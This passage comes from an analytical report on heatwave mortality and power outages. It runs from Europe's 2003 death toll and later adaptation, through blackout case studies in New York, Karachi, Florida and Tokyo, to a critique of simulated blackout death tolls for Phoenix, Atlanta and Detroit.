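| France | 1,482 | 1,706 | 15,251 | 1,051 | 19,490 |
| Spain | 4,268 | 2,751 | 6,461 | 1,611 | 15,090 |
| Germany | 642 | 1,159 | 7,295 | 259 | 9,355 |
| All 12 countries | 11,516 | 10,137 | 44,878 | 4,917 | 71,449 |

Earlier death totals ranged from 27,000 to 40,000. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, gave about 35,000 in *The European heatwave 2003* (2007). These totals added up national studies that covered different weeks and sometimes only cities. The total of about 40,000 from García-Herrera and colleagues includes 6,500 deaths in Spain and 3,134 in Italy, where the figure covers only the regional capitals and stops in mid-August. Robine and colleagues count about 25,500 more deaths in those two countries, which is most of the gap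 between 40,000 and their total of 71,000. Much of the rest comes from Germany, Portugal and the months outside August in France.

The new total also has weaknesses. It compares deaths in 2003 with a plain five-year average, which does not adjust for a growing number of old people or for falling death rates. Spanish deaths were still 8% above that average between October and December 2003, when there was no heatwave, so part of Spain's summer excess of 13.7% may have had other causes. In England and Wales, deaths were already 2.4% below the average before the summer, so the summer excess of 301 is probably too low. Robine and colleagues also had no data from Bosnia, Serbia, Greece, Romania or Bulgaria. The method cannot give a more precise total than "roughly 70,000". The French toll for August is much more certain, because four separate calculations put it between 14,700 and 16,000.

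### Would the victims have died soon anyway?

Mortality displacement does not explain most of the toll in France, because deaths did not fall below normal in the autumn. Fouillet and colleagues found normal mortality from 19 August to the end of November in every age group, region and type of place of death. *Impact of the 2003 heatwave on all-cause mortality in 9 French cities* (2006) reports 3,096 extra deaths and a later deficit of 253, or 8% of the excess.

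Valleron and Boumendil (2004) argued for a longer displacement, in which already vulnerable people lost five to eight months of life. France did have 23,000 fewer deaths than expected in 2004. But a displacement of that length should have reduced deaths sooner. If the victims had had six and a half months left on average, with the usual spread around that figure, about 40% of them, or 6,000 people, would have died by the end of November 2003 without the heat wave. Daily deaths would then have been about 4% below normal for more than three months, which would probably have been visible in the monthly totals.

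Fewer people than expected died in France in 2004. *The mortality impact of the August 2003 heat wave in France* (2008) attributes fewer than 5,000 of these missing deaths to displacement, meaning that the heat had killed people who would otherwise have died in 2004. One suggested explanation for the rest is that families and officials took better care of isolated old people after the disaster. Robine and colleagues add that the regions with unusually few deaths in 2004 were not those hit hardest by the heat. On these figures, about two-thirds of the victims would have lived at least until 2005. Displacement therefore reduces the French toll only slightly, and a count that stopped at the end of August 2003 would have been nearly right.

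### What has changed since 2003

In 2004 France introduced a national heat plan with weather-based warnings, daily monitoring of deaths and cool rooms in care homes. Local authorities also began visiting isolated people in hot weather. *Quantification of the heat wave effect on mortality in nine French cities* reports about 2,100 excess deaths in the next severe heatwave, in July 2006, compared with 6,452 predicted by a national model based on how earlier heat had affected deaths in France.

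Callahan and colleagues confirm the change over a longer period. In data from 2004 to 2019, two consecutive 30 °C days raised deaths by 46%, down from 136%. With that lower sensitivity, the weather of August 2003 would have killed 3,936 people instead of about 15,000. In today's climate, 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial temperature, the same weather pattern would be hotter and would kill about 6,200 people, compared with 26,800 if sensitivity had not changed since 2003. They cannot say how much of the improvement came from air conditioning and how much from warnings, visits and habits. This matters because a blackout would stop air conditioners and cool rooms, but neighbours could still visit.

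ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona, estimated in 2025 that heat had caused about 67,900 deaths in 32 European countries in the summer of 2022, 50,800 in 2023 and 62,800 in 2024. For 2025, Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated about 24,400 in 854 European cities. Spain attributed more than 1,000 deaths to heat in June 2026. None of these figures is directly comparable with the 70,000 deaths of 2003. ISGlobal derives heat deaths from exposure-response curves, which include the small risks of ordinary warm days, and its 32 countries have more than 500 million people, against about 345 million in the 12 that Robine and colleagues counted. The estimates amount to about 12 deaths per 100,000 people in 2024 and about 21 in 2003.

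### How much air conditioning protects

The best evidence on air conditioning comes from the United States, where it spread through a whole population within a few decades. In *Adapting to Climate Change* (2016), the economists Barreca, Clay and colleagues compared death rates on hot and mild days across the twentieth century. The extra deaths caused by a day averaging above 80 °F (27 °C) fell by 75%, with almost all of the fall after 1960. They tested home electricity, doctors per person and home air conditioning as possible explanations. Only air conditioning tracked the decline, and its spread was enough to account for essentially all of it.

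This is a statistical association across states and decades, and incomes, housing and medicine were also changing over that time. But it fits the physiology, since a cooled room removes the strain that heat puts on the heart and kidneys. If air conditioning prevents three of every four heat deaths, switching it off would multiply heat deaths on a hot day by about four.

A blackout in hot weather might leave Americans more vulnerable to heat than they were in the 1950s, before most had air conditioning. Many newer homes have sealed windows and little shade because their builders relied on air conditioning, their residents are less used to heat, and the population is older. But people can leave an overheated flat if somewhere nearby still has power, so the size of the area without electricity matters as well as the temperature.

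## Power cuts in hot weather: New York, Karachi, Florida and Tokyo

A blackout in hot weather stops fans, lifts, water pumps and oxygen machines as well as air conditioners, so only some of the resulting deaths are exposure deaths. Researchers have studied outages in New York in 2003, Florida in 2017 and around Tokyo in 2019. Karachi had repeated power cuts during an extreme heatwave in 2015. In Florida, one nursing home lost its cooling while the rest of its electricity stayed on, so this case comes close to showing the effect of heat alone.

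### New York: about a day without power

The blackout of 14 August 2003 stretched from New York to Ontario and affected 55 million people, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. In New York City it began at about 16:10, on a day when the temperature passed 32 °C. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the rest by that evening, a little over 24 hours after the failure.

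City officials attributed six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide. Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, estimated about 90. They fitted a model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005:

log(expected deaths) = long-term trend + season + day of the week + weather + blackout

The last term applies only to 14 and 15 August 2003, so it measures how far deaths on those two days exceeded what the other terms predict. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% interval 28% to 287%) and all other deaths by 25% (12% to 41%). Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* breaks the excess down into 38 deaths from heart and circulatory disease, 12 from accidents, three from respiratory disease and 37 from other illnesses. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout did not merely bring forward deaths that would have happened within days.

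New York had about 8 million people, so the death rate was about 1.1 per 100,000, three times the rate in Spain's mild-weather blackout of 2025. At the Spanish rate, New York would have had about 28 deaths, about 60 fewer than it did. Heat probably explains fewer than 60 of the deaths, because the flats had little time to heat up. If a flat with a thermal time constant of 30 hours started at 24 °C and the outdoor temperature averaged 29 °C, it would have reached only about 27 °C after a day. Sunny rooms and flats that had no air conditioning to begin with would have been hotter.

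A blackout could also cause deaths in more ways in New York. Firefighters had to free hundreds of people from lifts. According to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, buildings of more than six floors need electric pumps to supply water to their upper storeys. Many people therefore had neither running water nor a lift. An old person with heart disease on the fifteenth floor had to climb the stairs in the heat after fetching water or going somewhere cooler. Heat and exertion may both have contributed to some of the deaths from heart disease, and no statistical model could separate their effects.

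The NYC Health Department reports that deaths also rose in two smaller outages during heatwaves, in northern Manhattan in July 1999 and western Queens in July 2006. Each affected only about 200,000 people, so the numbers of deaths are very small. About four people a day would normally die in a population of that size, and the same percentage increase as in 2003 would add about one death a day.

### Karachi: a city with little cooling to lose

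In June 2015, a heatwave brought temperatures of up to 44.8 °C to Karachi, with high humidity and little wind. *The use of an ‘acclimatisation’ heatwave measure to compare temperature-related demand* reports that more than 1,200 people died in ten days. The heatwave covered Sindh, the province around Karachi, and reached 49 °C there. *Passive and low-energy strategies to improve sleep thermal comfort and energy resilience* reports at least 2,000 deaths from the heatwave as a whole.

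*Long-Term Impact of HEAT Educational Intervention in the Emergency Department in Karachi* attributes most of the 1,200 deaths to heat stroke and dehydration, which suggests that the figure covers only recognised heat deaths. For a population of about 20 million, the rate would be 6 per 100,000, or somewhat higher if the city was smaller in 2015. The fairest comparison is with France's certified heat deaths in August 2003, about 5.5 per 100,000. The rates are nearly equal, but Karachi's population is far younger than France's, so the heat must have been much deadlier there for people of the same age.

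Fewer than 5% of Pakistanis had air conditioning in 2010. The share in Karachi may have been higher, but most residents had none. Frequent power cuts stopped their fans and crippled the city's water supply while many people were fasting for about 15 hours a day during Ramadan.

Fans help most when people also have enough water. Moving air speeds up the evaporation of sweat, but when the air is hotter than the skin, which is at about 35 °C, it also carries more heat into the body. The extra evaporation far outweighs this heat if a person is sweating freely. A fan can do more harm than good to people who are dehydrated or too old to sweat much, because they have no more sweat to evaporate. People in Karachi who still had a working fan but no water therefore lost much of the fan's benefit.

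The power cuts almost certainly killed people in Karachi, but there is no good way to estimate how many. The dead were mainly old people, the poor, outdoor workers and people with chronic illnesses or disabilities. Street vendors and building labourers would have been in the heat even if the electricity had worked, and the authorities also responded poorly. The disaster is mainly a warning about places where people rely on fans and tap water to survive hot weather, and it doesn't show what happens when a city that depends on air conditioning loses it.

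### Florida: a nursing home without cooling

Hurricane Irma reached Florida on 10 September 2017. At about 15:00, the central air conditioning failed at the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a nursing home of about 150 beds near Miami. The storm had dislodged a fuse on a power pole, according to CBS Miami's *Judge Backs Revoking Hollywood Nursing Home License After Irma Deaths*. The building still had electricity, so the lights, fans and medical equipment worked.

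The most detailed account is *Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, LLC* (2019), an HHS Departmental Appeals Board ruling by a federal judge on whether the home had met the conditions for public funding. The weather was ordinary for the season. For the purpose of her ruling, the judge accepted the home's own figures, which were highs of 33 °C on 11 September and 32 °C on the 12th. With the humidity, these felt like 41 °C and 36 °C. The government's lawyers had submitted outdoor temperatures of up to 47 °C, which is implausible for the Florida coast.

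The maintenance manager had tried to rent 20 portable coolers before the storm and obtained ten, which the home shared with a psychiatric hospital in the same building. Together they had about a tenth of the capacity of the system they replaced. Staff put seven in the nursing home's corridors, including three on the upper floor, and none in residents' rooms. A portable cooler gives off more heat at the back than it removes at the front, so it must blow its exhaust outdoors, but these blew it into the space above the ceiling. An engineer for the government testified that this heated the floor of the storey above, while the home's engineer thought the effect was slight.

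Nobody measured the temperature in the bedrooms. At 04:16 on 12 September, a 70-year-old woman had a body temperature of 38.9 °C. Staff recorded a normal temperature that afternoon and did not move her. Later that day the manager told the administrator that some patients did not look good.

The first emergency call came at 03:01 on 13 September, 60 hours after the cooling failed. By 07:00, ambulance crews had found seven residents dead or dying, aged from 70 to 96, with body temperatures between 40.1 °C and 43.3 °C. All seven, including two pairs of roommates, lived in the west wing of the upper floor, where the windows opened only 15 to 20 cm. They depended on staff for most or all of their daily needs, and most took medicines that make heat more dangerous. The crews found the building hotter than the night air outside, and the upper floor hotter than the lower.

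A state judge, Mary Li Creasy, found that the temperature on the upper floor had passed 38 °C. At 75% humidity, that is just past the six-hour survival limit for older adults given in the first section. That limit is for people in reasonable health, and these residents were very ill, so a lower temperature over two and a half days could have killed them.

The count of deaths varies with its purpose. The federal ruling lists eight deaths from heat stroke. Creasy found clear evidence of harm from heat in nine of 12 cases, and prosecutors charged the administrator over nine of the 12 deaths, according to the Broward State Attorney's Office's *Statement regarding the Hollywood Hills nursing home ruling* (2023). A judge acquitted him, finding that prosecutors had not proved he should have known that residents' lives were in danger (Associated Press, 2023). *Association Between Exposure to Hurricane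 Irma and Mortality and Hospitalization* (Dosa, Skarha and colleagues, 2020) cites 14 deaths. Twelve deaths would be about 8% of residents if the home were full, and one or two deaths a week would be normal in a nursing home of that size.

Ambulance crews took the first victim to a hospital across the street, and its workers later helped to clear the building. Staff had phoned the electricity company and the governor's mobile phone. Creasy concluded that they did nothing more because they thought the power was about to return. Moving frail people also has risks. In four earlier hurricanes, nursing home residents who evacuated were more likely to die than those who stayed, and after Hurricane Ida in 2021, 12 people died when seven homes moved their residents to a warehouse. A manager who expects power within hours has good reason to wait, but that reason weakens as the building gets hotter.

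### Florida's other nursing homes

The heat deaths at Hollywood Hills were easy to recognise because they came within hours of each other and crews measured the victims' body temperatures. Officials recorded almost no heat deaths elsewhere. *Deaths Related to Hurricane Irma* (Issa, Ramadugu and colleagues, 2018) covers the storm's deaths in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. A correction, *Erratum* (2019), gives 17 heat-related deaths, 14 of them in a single Florida nursing home.

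Skarha, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, looked for deaths that officials had missed. They compared 27,892 residents of 299 Florida nursing homes that lost power with 26,203 residents of 292 that did not. All were aged 65 or over and had been through the same hurricane, so the comparison removes much of the storm's other harm. In the homes that lost power, the odds of dying were 25% higher within seven days (confidence interval 5% to 48%) and 12% higher within 30 days (2% to 23%).

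About 0.9% of Florida's nursing home residents die in a normal week, judging by deaths in September 2015. A 25% increase would then mean about 60 extra deaths in the first week, or roughly 210 per 100,000 residents of the homes that lost power. The 30-day result suggests that these people were not about to die anyway. If power loss had raised deaths by 25% for one week and had no effect afterwards, deaths over 30 days would have risen by about 6%, or by less if some of those who died in the first week would otherwise have died later in the month. The estimated 30-day increase is 12%, although its interval includes 6%.

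Power loss may not explain all of the extra deaths. Residents of the homes that lost power were slightly older and frailer, and Skarha and colleagues adjusted for the type, size and quality of the home but not for the age of its residents. In the homes that lost power, 46.7% of residents were over 84, against 43.5% in the others. Even if people over 84 died at twice the rate of the rest, this difference would raise deaths by only about 2%. A more serious problem is that the homes that lost power may have been in places where the wind did more damage, blocked more roads and kept more staff away.

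Skarha and colleagues, however, counted a home as having lost power even if the outage was brief. They knew the length of the outage for only some homes, of which 31% lost power for more than two days and 24% for one to two days. They did not know which homes had generators that could run air conditioning. Many residents of the homes that lost power were probably never very hot, so the effect on those who were must have been larger than 25%. The study also left out 85 homes that evacuated, probably including Hollywood Hills.

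Dosa and colleagues measured the effect of the whole storm by comparing residents in 2017 with those in 2015. Within 30 days there were 262 more deaths among 61,564 residents, a rise of about 12%. That is more than twice the 123 deaths that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had reported for all of Florida. If a little over half of the residents lost power and their death rate was 12% higher than the others', the power loss would account for about half of the 262 deaths. The rest would have come from evacuation, missing staff and the other effects of the hurricane. Hua, Hyer and colleagues (*Hurricane Irma's Impact on Assisted Living Residents' Rates of Hospitalization*, 2020) found that 30-day deaths in assisted living, where residents need less care, were 22% higher than in 2015. They did not compare communities that lost power with those that did not.

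Florida now requires nursing homes to have enough backup power and fuel to keep the temperature at or below 27 °C for 96 hours. That would have covered the whole Hollywood Hills outage, but a home would need more fuel to get through an outage lasting a week.

### The Tokyo area: measuring an outage by the missing electricity

A typhoon struck the region around Tokyo on 9 September 2019, and hot days followed. Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues (2024), in *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, studied seven prefectures there. They left out Tokyo itself because it had no suitable ambulance data. They divided the area into 136 fire department districts, of which 46 lost power, and counted 93,200 household outages of more than 12 hours. The mean temperature that day was about 28 °C in both the districts that lost power and the others. More than 90% of households in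 the area had air conditioning.

Most studies of blackouts treat a place as simply with or without power. Yamasaki and colleagues used the electricity company's data to measure how much power each district had lost. They predicted the electricity that a district would normally have used, given the temperature, humidity, day of the week and time of year, and compared it with actual use:

electricity reduction = (predicted use − actual use) / predicted use

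On the day of the typhoon, the worst-hit district, Awa, used 88% less electricity than predicted. This measure can track the gradual return of power and does not depend on outage reports, but it does not show who lost power. A 20% reduction could mean that a fifth of homes had no electricity, or that a large factory had closed.

Yamasaki and colleagues first compared the 46 districts with their neighbours, before and after the typhoon. They allowed for each district's normal level of deaths and compared it only with others in the same prefecture on the same day. In the first three days, ambulances took twice as many people to hospital with heat illness as the comparison predicted, and the excess lasted six days. Deaths from all causes were 11% higher than expected for three days (interval 2% to 22%), then returned to normal. Normally about 3.1 people per 100,000 died each day, so the increase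 was about one extra death per 100,000 over the three days. This is an average over everyone in the affected districts, including many people who still had power.

They then tested whether heat was to blame by checking whether hot days were more dangerous where electricity use had fallen more. This was true for heat illness. With normal electricity use, a day averaging 30 °C had about 10 times as many ambulance cases of heat illness as a day averaging 25.7 °C. With a 20% reduction, it had about 23 times as many. The increase was larger for women than for men, and it affected people under 65 as well as older people.

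The researchers found no evidence that reducing electricity use increased deaths from heat. The hotter day raised deaths by 10% with normal electricity use and by 4% with a 20% reduction. The ratio of the second relative risk to the first was 0.95, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22.

This result is weaker evidence against an increase in heat deaths than it looks. Suppose a 20% reduction meant a fifth of homes without power, and that losing air conditioning quadrupled the extra deaths on a hot day, as the American evidence in the previous section suggests. Deaths on the hotter day would rise by 40% in those homes and by 10% in the others, or by 16% overall. The ratio would then be 1.16 / 1.10, or about 1.05, which is well inside the interval, so the study could not have detected even a fourfold effect. Ambulance calls for heat illness are a more sensitive measure because they leave out the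 thousands of deaths that have nothing to do with heat.

Some of the 11% increase may still have come from harms of the outage other than heat. Chiba, the worst-hit prefecture, officially registered nine deaths as related to the disaster. Seven were attributed to the power outage in general, one to a home oxygen machine without electricity, and one to heat illness together with other effects of the outage. Injuries and drowning caused few of the prefecture's deaths, so the typhoon itself is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

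### Comparing the death rates

| Place | Weather | Length of outage | Extra deaths per 100,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | High above 32 °C | Up to about 28 hours | 1.1 | Excess deaths among all residents, two days |
| Karachi, 2015 | High of 44.8 °C | Repeated cuts | About 6 | Recognised heat deaths among all residents, ten days |
| Florida nursing homes, 2017 | Highs of 32 to 33 °C near Miami | Varied, often more than a day | About 210 | Homes with and without power, seven days |
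| Tokyo area, 2019 | Daily mean of 28 °C | More than 12 hours | About 1 | Districts with and without power, three days |

The rate for the Florida nursing homes is about 200 times the rate for New York, although the weather was similar. Most of this gap exists because nursing homes house the people most likely to die in any week. The Florida rate therefore should not be applied to a whole city, or the New York rate to a care home.

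None of these events combined a severe heatwave, several days without power and a large population that depends on air conditioning. New York's outage was short, Karachi had little air conditioning, and many places kept their electricity during the storms in Florida and Japan. Houston came closer in July 2024, when Hurricane Beryl left millions of people without electricity or air conditioning during a dangerous heatwave, according to Climate Central's *Heat Season Power Outages* (2024). About 95% of Texan households have air conditioning. Climate Central gives no death toll for Houston.

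Such outages are becoming more common in the United States. Climate Central counted 399 major weather-related power outages between May and September in the ten years to 2023, compared with 245 from 2000 to 2009. Each affected at least 50,000 homes and businesses or cut at least 300 megawatts of supply. Texas had the most of any state, with 107 since 2000. The count includes short outages and outages on mild days, so it is a poor measure of how often people are in danger from heat.

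## Phoenix, Atlanta and Detroit: a simulated blackout in a heat wave

Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, simulated a blackout of several days during a severe heatwave and estimated 6 deaths in Atlanta, 221 in Detroit and about 13,250 in Phoenix, nearly 1% of the city's residents. The well-known Phoenix figure depends heavily on one step of the calculation.

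### How the simulation works

For each city, the team chose a real five-day heatwave from 1980 to 2009 that was hotter than about 90% of heatwaves in that period. Phoenix's heatwave lasted from 20 to 24 July 2006, with temperatures ranging from 32 °C at night to 45 °C in the afternoon. A weather model recreated the outdoor temperature for every square kilometre. The team fed these temperatures into EnergyPlus, the US Department of Energy's building model, to simulate indoor temperatures in one-storey houses, two-storey houses and blocks of flats. The simulated buildings had the age, materials and insulation typical of each city, and their windows opened whenever that would cool the rooms.

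The residents were computer-generated, with ages, sexes, races and incomes that matched the census for each neighbourhood. The team placed each one in a nearby building and gave them the daily routine of a similar person in a national time-use survey. They could then calculate an "individually experienced temperature", the average of the temperatures at home, at work, outdoors and in vehicles, weighted by the time spent in each.

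With the power on, homes with central air conditioning stayed at 24 °C. In the blackout, everyone stayed at home and no home had cooling for 48 hours. Power returned over the next 72 hours, first to the homes closest to electrical substations. The team had earlier found that recent American blackouts affecting at least a million customers lasted a median of about 120 hours.

The last step was to turn indoor heat into deaths. Published exposure-response curves use outdoor temperature, so the team needed to find the outdoor temperature that would normally go with the heat people experienced in the blackout. They fitted a straight line to days when the power was on, then solved it for the outdoor temperature:

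experienced temperature = a + b × outdoor temperature + personal terms

equivalent outdoor temperature = (experienced temperature − a − personal terms) / b

The personal terms cover building type, age, sex, income and occupation. The coefficient b is how many degrees a person's experienced temperature rises for each degree it gets hotter outside. The team entered the equivalent temperature into the mortality curves of Gasparrini and colleagues for the three cities. They also entered it into separate curves for emergency department visits in Phoenix and Atlanta, but no such curve existed for Detroit.

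| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with central air conditioning | 94% | 53% | 99% |
| Outdoor temperature | 25–36 °C | 22–35 °C | 32–45 °C |
| Heat deaths, power on | 2 | 107 | 19 |
| Heat deaths, blackout | 6 | 221 | about 13,250 |
| Blackout deaths per 100,000 | 1.4 | 31 | 917 |
| Emergency visits, power on | 76 | – | 260 |
| Emergency visits, blackout | about 12,540 | – | about 816,570 |

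The rise in Phoenix from 19 deaths to 13,250 is about 700-fold, or roughly 70,000%. Stone and colleagues mistakenly describe it as "about 700%", and The Copper Courier's *Researchers Applied Phoenix's 2006 Heat Wave to Today's Climate* repeats the figure.

### Testing the Phoenix figure

The paper gives no baseline death rate, so the calculations below use an assumed rate of 700 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a rough figure for a fairly young American city. That is 9.6 deaths per 100,000 in five days. A further 917 would raise the death rate to almost a hundred times normal. The death rate in France was a little over two and a half times normal at the peak of the 2003 heatwave.

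The team's mortality curve for Phoenix has a slope of 0.0539 per degree, so each extra degree above 33.3 °C multiplies deaths by e^0.0539, an increase of about 5.5%. If the risk were the same for everyone, the equivalent temperature would have to exceed the threshold by

ln(1 + 917 / 9.6) / 0.0539 ≈ 85 °C

That is a daily average of about 118 °C, but the data behind the curve stop at 40.6 °C. Changing the baseline makes little difference, since 1,000 deaths per 100,000 a year would still require 78 °C above the threshold. If equivalent temperatures varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 °C, their average would still need to be about 74 °C above the threshold. The slope of 0.0539 is already steep, since the curve's 21% rise in deaths over 7.3 °C averages only 0.026 per degree. It presumably describes the hottest part of the curve.

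Such extreme temperatures can come out of the conversion because it divides by b. In Phoenix nearly every home has air conditioning, so a hotter day hardly changes what the average resident experiences, and b is close to zero. A small rise in experienced temperature then becomes a huge rise in equivalent outdoor temperature. The published deaths show how large this effect must have been in each city, using the same baseline for all three:

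| City | Rise in experienced temperature in the blackout | Rise in equivalent outdoor temperature needed to give the deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2.2 °C | about 7 °C | 3 |
| Detroit | 1.6 °C | about 5 °C | 3 |
| Phoenix | 6.4 °C | about 82 °C | 13 |

A ratio above 1 is reasonable. Ibbetson, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Exposure–Mortality Relationships for Indoor Heat*, show mathematically that if indoor temperature rises less than outdoor temperature, each indoor degree must account for more deaths than each outdoor degree. In 616 English living rooms, the temperature rose by 0.40 °C for each degree outdoors, which would give a ratio of 2.5. They also cite a Chinese study in which deaths rose by 5.5% per degree indoors and 3.0% per degree outdoors. But their proof assumes that indoor temperatures exceed the danger threshold only slightly, and homes in a desert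 city without power would be far above it.

A ratio of 13 would mean that each extra degree of experienced temperature doubles the risk of death in Phoenix. The most likely explanation is that the conversion mixes up two groups. On a hot day with the power on, most heat victims are outdoors or in homes without working cooling, and their surroundings warm almost as much as the outside air. The average resident is in a room at 24 °C. The conversion attributes the first group's deaths to the very small temperature change that the average resident experiences, which makes everyone appear extremely sensitive to heat. The straight line is also a problem because *Residential indoor temperatures and health* notes that the relationship between indoor and outdoor temperature is not always linear.

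Other ratios give very different tolls. Many studies of buildings, including *Cost-benefit analysis of interventions to protect care home residents in England*, count one degree indoors as one degree outdoors. With that rule and the Phoenix slope, the blackout would kill about 80 people, compared with about 300 using the ratio of 3 from Atlanta and Detroit. Both figures are probably too low, because they treat everyone as average and ignore the cumulative effect of several hot days. At the Paris region's death rate in August 2003, a city the size of Phoenix would have about 640 deaths. Paris had much milder weather, but an older population.

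The age of the victims is another reason to doubt the simulated death toll. About 130,000 of the simulated residents of Phoenix are over 65. If nine in ten of the dead were in this group, as in France in 2003, about 9% of the city's older people would die within five days, roughly the same share as at the Hollywood Hills nursing home, where all the residents were frail.

The estimates of emergency visits depend on a similar extrapolation. The team had to cap each person's risk at 1, and the Phoenix total is equivalent to more than half the population going to hospital. The visits are also hard to reconcile with the deaths, because in the blackout there are about 2,000 emergency visits for every death in Atlanta and about 60 in Phoenix.

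### Why Atlanta's toll is so low

The Atlanta estimate has the opposite weakness: its mortality curve has a slope of only 0.0129. Each degree adds 1.3% to deaths, compared with about 12% in Detroit. The 6 deaths imply an equivalent temperature about 11 °C above Atlanta's threshold. With Detroit's slope, the same heat would kill about 90 people.

Atlanta's shallow slope is based on deaths between 1985 and 2006, when many of its homes had working air conditioning, and a blackout would remove that protection. The conversion is meant to correct for this but seems to do too little here. It adds only four deaths for the blackout, or about 1 per 100,000. That is close to New York's rate in 2003 after about a day without power in milder heat, and the rate should be higher for a five-day outage at 36 °C.

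The Detroit estimate is the least doubtful of the three. Nearly half of the city's homes had no central air conditioning, so the curve already reflects many people living in hot rooms, and the blackout calculation extrapolates only slightly beyond the data. The estimate of 31 deaths per 100,000 is also close to the French average of 25 for August 2003.

### The comparison with homeless people

Stone and colleagues checked the Phoenix result against deaths among people who already live without air conditioning. In 2021, heat killed 130 of about 8,200 homeless people in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. That is about 1,580 per 100,000, the same order of magnitude as the simulated 917. The researchers acknowledge that the 2021 figure covers a whole warm season rather than five days, and that homeless people differ from other residents in health and in how used they are to heat. Spread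 evenly from May to September, the 2021 rate would be only about 50 per 100,000 in five days.

Deaths come in clusters, though, so July 2023 is a fairer test. *Why has Arizona's heat-related death rate increased tenfold in twenty years?*, by Smith, Goff and Kaufman, reports more than 400 heat deaths in the county that month, during 31 consecutive days of at least 43 °C. About half of the year's victims were homeless, and a count that year found nearly 5,000 people sleeping outdoors. If half of the July victims were among them, about 4% of them died that month, or roughly 650 per 100,000 in an average five days. More than 75 people died in the worst three days, equivalent to over 1,200 per 100,000 in five days on the same assumptions.

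This is the best evidence for the Phoenix estimate, because it shows that desert heat can kill about 1% of a group within days. But the group is extremely vulnerable, and its true death rate is lower than these figures because the count of people sleeping outdoors is too low. Drugs or alcohol contributed to nearly two-thirds of the county's heat deaths in 2023, and about three-quarters of victims died outdoors. Smith and colleagues quote an estimate by David Hondula, who directs Phoenix's heat office and was one of Stone's co-authors, that a person sleeping outdoors there has 200 to 300 times the average risk of dying from heat. Most people in a blackout would have shade and a bed, and many would have water.

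The homeless share of heat deaths has changed little since. Maricopa County reports that 49% of those who died of heat in 2024 were homeless, and Blaze Radio's *Maricopa County sees drop in heat related deaths despite challenges* (2026) gives 48% for 2025. Homeless people make up less than 0.2% of the population. Although the electricity stayed on throughout these years, by late September 2026 the county was on course for more than 600 heat deaths for the third time in four years, according to *The Valley is on pace for a dramatic spike in heat deaths* (Buchanan, 2026).

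### What the simulation leaves out

In the simulation, nobody drives to a cooler town or moves frail people to a building with a generator. Stone and colleagues point out that many people could leave if the blackout covered only one region, but they estimate that the cooling centres in each of the three cities could hold no more than 1 to 2% of residents.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. The mortality curves come from years when hospitals had electricity and room for patients. Phoenix has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds and Atlanta fewer than 2,000, so even a small fraction of the predicted visits would overwhelm them. The curves also ignore the added danger of several hot days in a row, which accounted for about half of the deaths in France in 2003. Ashley Ward, who directs Duke University's Heat Policy Innovation Hub, called the study "valuable" but noted that it leaves out humidity,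 which could raise the toll in the Southeast. Her comments are from a Washington Post article excerpted in a forum post, hatrack's *Study* (2023).

Officials in Arizona focused mainly on how likely such an event was. An executive at Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electricity company, told The Copper Courier that it plans for temperatures of 117 °F (47 °C) with 15% of supply in reserve, and could import power from hundreds of miles away. Stone accepted that a blackout during a heat wave was unlikely. He said his team chose Phoenix because "we think it's the most dangerous place".

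### Later estimates

After Hurricane Beryl blacked out Houston, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist in Texas, proposed a simpler method. *How many people did the Beryl blackout kill?* (Dessler, 2024) assumes that a city without power becomes as sensitive to heat as a city that is not used to it. Dessler applied Houston's temperatures to the mortality curves of Chicago and Seattle and subtracted the deaths predicted by Houston's own curve. Assuming the whole city lost power for two days and half of it for the next three, he estimated 63 extra deaths using Chicago's curve and 361 using Seattle's. News reports had attributed perhaps a dozen deaths to heat. If Beryl had struck during one of the hottest five-day periods in Texas, in August 2011, the estimates would have been 232 and 863.

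For Phoenix, the same method gives 1,200 and 2,800 deaths, about a tenth and a fifth of the 2023 estimate. Dessler considers his results only order-of-magnitude estimates and writes that no data exist to test either approach. His method also extrapolates, because Chicago and Seattle have never had days averaging 38 °C, and both cities had electricity when the curves were measured. He does not specify whether his figures are for the city of Phoenix or its much larger metropolitan area. If they are for the city alone, they equal about 80 and 190 deaths per 100,000 residents.

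Together, the calculations suggest between several hundred and a few thousand deaths in Phoenix. More than 10,000 deaths are possible, given what happens to people sleeping outdoors, but the 2023 calculation is not good evidence for a toll that high.

A newer model doesn't use mortality curves. Calvin Lin, Zoltan Nagy and colleagues matched each of the 213,626 single-family homes in Austin, Texas, to one of 717 building models by age, windows, size and roof type, according to the UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *When Blackouts Occur During Heat Waves, Austin Homes Pose Major Risk*. They simulated three days without power at outdoor temperatures above 43 °C, then compared the indoor conditions with what people of different ages can survive.

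Without power, 85% of the homes became hot enough to pose a significant risk of death to an older person, and about 15% were dangerous for healthy younger adults (Nagy, *It could be more dangerous inside your house during a heat wave*, 2026). "Significant" meant a heat-risk score of at least 20% (Hoodline, *Austin blackout heatwave could turn homes into deadly traps for seniors*, 2026). The score cannot be converted into a number of deaths, and the study leaves out blocks of flats.

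The simulation is more useful for showing who would be in danger first. Newer, well-insulated homes mostly stayed survivable for an older person for all three days. Older homes with single-pane windows and leaky walls became dangerous almost immediately. In a third group, the temperature rose slowly each day, which Nagy thinks could give people a false sense of security until it was too late. Homes of different types can stand on the same street, so a rescue service cannot rely on outdoor temperature to decide which homes to check.

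### Air conditioning, roofs and trees

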